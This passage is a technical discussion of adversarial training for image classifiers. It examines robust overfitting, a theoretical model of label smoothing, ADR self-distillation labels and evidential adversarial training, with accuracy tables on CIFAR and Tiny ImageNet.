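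CAS dropped similarly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a different measure of perturbation size, and with a vision transformer. It hardly changed at a perturbation bound of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting.

These results show that the two quantities change together, but not that losing shared features causes the loss of robustness. Memorising the training images could reduce both. CAS is also an imperfect guide to robustness. The network trained at 8/255 has a lower CAS at the end of training than at epoch 10, but it is 5.6 points more robust.

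Soft labels from a teacher network seem to prevent much of the decline. With such labels, Wei and colleagues found no large difference in CAS between the best and last points in training. But a teacher would normally give "truck" more probability than "frog" for a picture of a car, so this experiment supports labels that reflect similarity between classes and doesn't test uniform ones.

### The three-class model

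Wei and colleagues do analyse uniform smoothing in theory. Their model has three classes and six features. Class $i$ has its own feature $x_{E,i}$, and each pair of classes shares one, with $x_{C,j}$ present in the two classes other than $j$. A feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and an absent one is zero. The logit of class $i$ is

$$z_i = w_1 x_{E,i} + w_2\sum_{j\ne i}x_{C,j}, \qquad w_1, w_2 \ge 0$$

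The attacker can change each feature by $\varepsilon < \mu/2$. The loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ on large weights. Under the strongest attack, its average is

$$(2\varepsilon-\mu)\,w_1 + \Big(2\varepsilon-\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big)w_2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

On average, both kinds of feature separate the true class from each wrong class equally well. The extra $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ arises because the shared features vary from image to image, which gives one of the wrong classes a higher logit than the other, and the loss counts only the higher one. Training therefore sets $w_2$ to zero when $\varepsilon$ exceeds

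$$\varepsilon_0 = \tfrac12\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big)$$

but keeps $w_1$ positive for every $\varepsilon$ below $\mu/2$.

Wei and colleagues then prove that raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ always makes the true class more likely to beat any single wrong class under attack. They take this as evidence that training discards useful features. But a prediction is correct only if the true class beats both wrong classes. With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the change raises the chance of beating a given wrong class from 65.5% to 71.4% but lowers the chance of beating both from 65.5% to 57.4%. In this model, a small weight on the shared features raises robust accuracy only if $\varepsilon < \varepsilon_0$, which is exactly when training keeps them. The model therefore doesn't explain why losing shared features would make a network less robust.

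The theorem on label smoothing uses a loss that moves a share $\beta < 1/3$ of the label to the wrong classes:

$$(1-\beta)\Big(\max_{j\ne i}z_j - z_i\Big) - \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j\ne i}z_j$$

With this loss, training keeps the shared features up to a larger perturbation, $\varepsilon_1 = \frac12\big(\frac{\mu}{1-\beta}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\big)$, and gives them more weight at every $\varepsilon$ below that. (If the noise is small enough, this threshold exceeds $\mu/2$ and training always keeps them.)

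The result depends on the last term, which lowers the loss whenever the wrong-class logits rise, even if the true-class logit rises by the same amount. Cross-entropy with softmax doesn't behave like this, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding $\beta\max_{j\ne i}z_j$ to the loss restores that property and gives

$$(1-\beta)\Big(\max_{j\ne i}z_j - z_i\Big) + \beta\Big(\max_{j\ne i}z_j-\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\Big)$$

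The second part now penalises any difference between the two wrong-class logits. Shared features create such differences, so uniform smoothing makes training drop these features sooner. The table gives the thresholds for $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with the attack unchanged.

| Label and loss | Largest $\varepsilon$ at which training keeps shared features |
|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.359 |
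| Uniform smoothing, original loss | 0.415 |
| Uniform smoothing, corrected loss | 0.343 |
| All of $\beta$ on the leading wrong class, corrected loss | 0.359 |

The model is too simple to predict what happens in a real network, but it gives no good reason to expect uniform smoothing to preserve shared features.

### Soft labels based on the network's own predictions

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) replaces uniform smoothing with labels that reflect the similarities in each image. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, take these labels from a running average of the network's own weights, so they need no separate teacher. For each clean image, ADR works as follows:

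1. Divide the averaged network's logits by a temperature $\tau$ and apply softmax to get probabilities $P_t$. A high temperature makes them more even.
2. Choose how much to rely on $P_t$. The weight is $\lambda$ if the averaged network is right. If it is wrong, subtract the difference between the probabilities of its predicted class and the true class to get $\lambda_i$, with a minimum of zero.
3. Form the label $\lambda_i P_t + (1-\lambda_i)\,e_y$, where $e_y$ is the ordinary hard label.
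4. Use this label both to generate the attack and to train the network.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the averaged network assigns a picture of a dog a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The new label is then 0.68 for "dog", 0.24 for "cat", and 0.08 for the other eight classes together. If the averaged network instead assigns 0.3 to "dog" and 0.5 to "cat", $\lambda_i$ falls to 0.6 and the label is 0.58 for "dog" and 0.30 for "cat". The true class always keeps the highest probability. During training on CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 2, so the labels depend more on the network's predictions as those improve.

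The table gives accuracy with hard labels and with ADR for a ResNet-18 at 8/255. "Best" means the point in training with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

| Dataset and training method | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.52% → 82.41% | 48.81% → 50.38% | 43.19% → 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.95% → 83.40% | 50.10% → 51.02% | 48.17% → 50.40% |
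| CIFAR-100, PGD | 55.81% → 56.10% | 24.95% → 26.87% | 19.66% → 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 56.37% → 56.54% | 24.71% → 26.42% | 23.78% → 25.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD | 45.87% → 48.19% | 18.06% → 19.46% | 15.86% → 18.83% |
| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 48.49% → 51.82% | 17.35% → 19.17% | 16.40% → 18.86% |

ADR raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points at the best checkpoint. In five of the six comparisons the gain is larger at the last checkpoint, so ADR usually reduces robust overfitting. The exception is CIFAR-100 with TRADES, where the drop from the best checkpoint to the last grew from 0.93 to 1.27 percentage points. Clean accuracy improves clearly only on Tiny ImageNet.

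These gains are over hard labels, so they combine the benefit of softer labels with any benefit from class similarity. Uniform smoothing is the limiting case of ADR as $\tau$ goes to infinity, and Wu and colleagues included it in a search over fixed values of $\tau$ and $\lambda$. Clean accuracy was highest at $\tau = 3$ with a small $\lambda$, and robust accuracy was highest with a larger $\lambda$ and a well-chosen $\tau$. This favours structured labels over uniform ones, although ADR also had more chances to do well because it has two settings to search over and label smoothing has only one.

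ADR helps less when developers already use other remedies for robust overfitting. On a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10, averaging the weights and training against small changes to them gave 87.42% clean accuracy and 55.01% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding ADR lowered clean accuracy to 86.11% and raised AutoAttack accuracy to 55.26%. With the same two remedies and TRADES on a ResNet-18, ADR lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the TRADES penalty, which already acts as a soft target.

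### Evidence for the wrong classes

A method from 2026 does push the wrong classes toward equality. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, want a classifier that can decline to answer when it is unsure. Their network returns a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class. With $\alpha_k = e_k+1$ and $S = \sum_k\alpha_k$, the predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$, and a small $S$ means that the network has little evidence for any class. The loss on a clean image is

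$$-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

where $\tilde\alpha$ is $\alpha$ with the true class's evidence removed. Dir stands for the Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. When all its parameters are 1, every set is equally likely.

The KL term is zero only if no wrong class has any evidence, but it also depends on how evidence is spread across the wrong classes. With ten classes, nine units of evidence for "cat" in a picture of a dog give a divergence of 4.80, while one unit for each of the nine wrong classes gives 1.14. The term therefore both reduces the evidence for the wrong classes and makes it more even. The true class keeps its evidence, so the result is closer to guided complement entropy than to the uniform wrong-class target. Another loss trains the network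 to produce similar evidence for clean and attacked images, which extends the effect to attacked ones.

The table compares this method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), with three others on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-34-10 and basic data augmentation. TRADES-AWP adds training against small changes to the weights, and IKL-AT uses a modified KL divergence in place of the TRADES penalty. AUGRC is the share of images that the system accepts but misclassifies, averaged over different rejection thresholds, so lower is better.

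| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.11% | 51.63% | 2.79 | 12.32 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 3.58 | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 3.48 | 11.27 |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 2.20 | 10.70 |

EV-AT is about three points more accurate than the other methods on clean images and slightly less robust than the two strongest. It also has the lowest AUGRC, a score that depends on accuracy and on whether the network gives lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. AUGRC doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

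It isn't clear how much the KL term contributes. Sournac and colleagues replaced the whole evidential loss, including the KL term, with cross-entropy. Average accuracy over clean and attacked images fell from 71.51% to 69.56%, and AUGRC rose from 6.67 to 7.88, but some of this change may come from removing the rest of the loss.

### What changes for an auxiliary branch

None of these methods has an auxiliary branch. The main classifier's output is the prediction, and the resemblance between cars and trucks is useful information for making it. Developers delete an auxiliary branch after training, so its output matters only through its effect on the gradient that the branch sends to the shared layers.

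The benefit of softer labels probably doesn't carry over to wrong-class targets on a separate branch. ADR reduces robust overfitting by removing the pressure on the main output to be fully confident. With a separate branch, the main output keeps its hard label and therefore that pressure, which Wei and colleagues blame for the loss of shared features.

A branch with a uniform target also uses shared features. Suppose a feature reveals only that an image shows a car or a truck, with equal probability. The branch's best output is then 0.056 for each of these two classes and 0.111 for each of the others. This achieves 27% of the possible reduction in its loss, compared with 70% for an ordinary classifier. The rest depends on telling cars from trucks. The branch therefore benefits more from class-specific features, and less from shared ones, than an ordinary classifier does. A strong enough gradient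 from the branch might push the shared layers away from the cross-class features that ADR and distillation are supposed to protect.

The uniform target absorbs non-robust features slightly better when attacks favor some wrong classes over others. In the simplified case where attacks pick a wrong class at random, the non-robust feature of an attacked image lowers the branch's loss by only 0.0007. If attacks instead turn animals only into other animals and vehicles only into other vehicles, a cat's non-robust feature in an attacked image means that the image shows some other animal. The non-robust feature then lowers the loss by 0.0098, which is still far less than the 0.105 from the robust feature.

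Replacing the uniform target with a fixed set of similar classes could make absorption harder, because the branch could then match its target by recognising dogs from their robust features and outputting "cat". Using the class that each attack produces as the target, as AAT does, avoids part of this problem because that class can differ between two pictures of dogs.

Treating the wrong classes equally may therefore do little harm, or even work better, in a branch that developers discard. A developer could test this by training the same network with three different targets for the branch: the uniform one, one based on the averaged network's probabilities for the wrong classes, and one that shuffles those probabilities among the wrong classes in a random order fixed for each true class. If only the target based on real similarities improved the main output's clean accuracy or its accuracy under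 AutoAttack, similarity would matter for the branch too. Measuring CAS in the shared layers at the best and last checkpoints would show whether the uniform target weakens the cross-class features.
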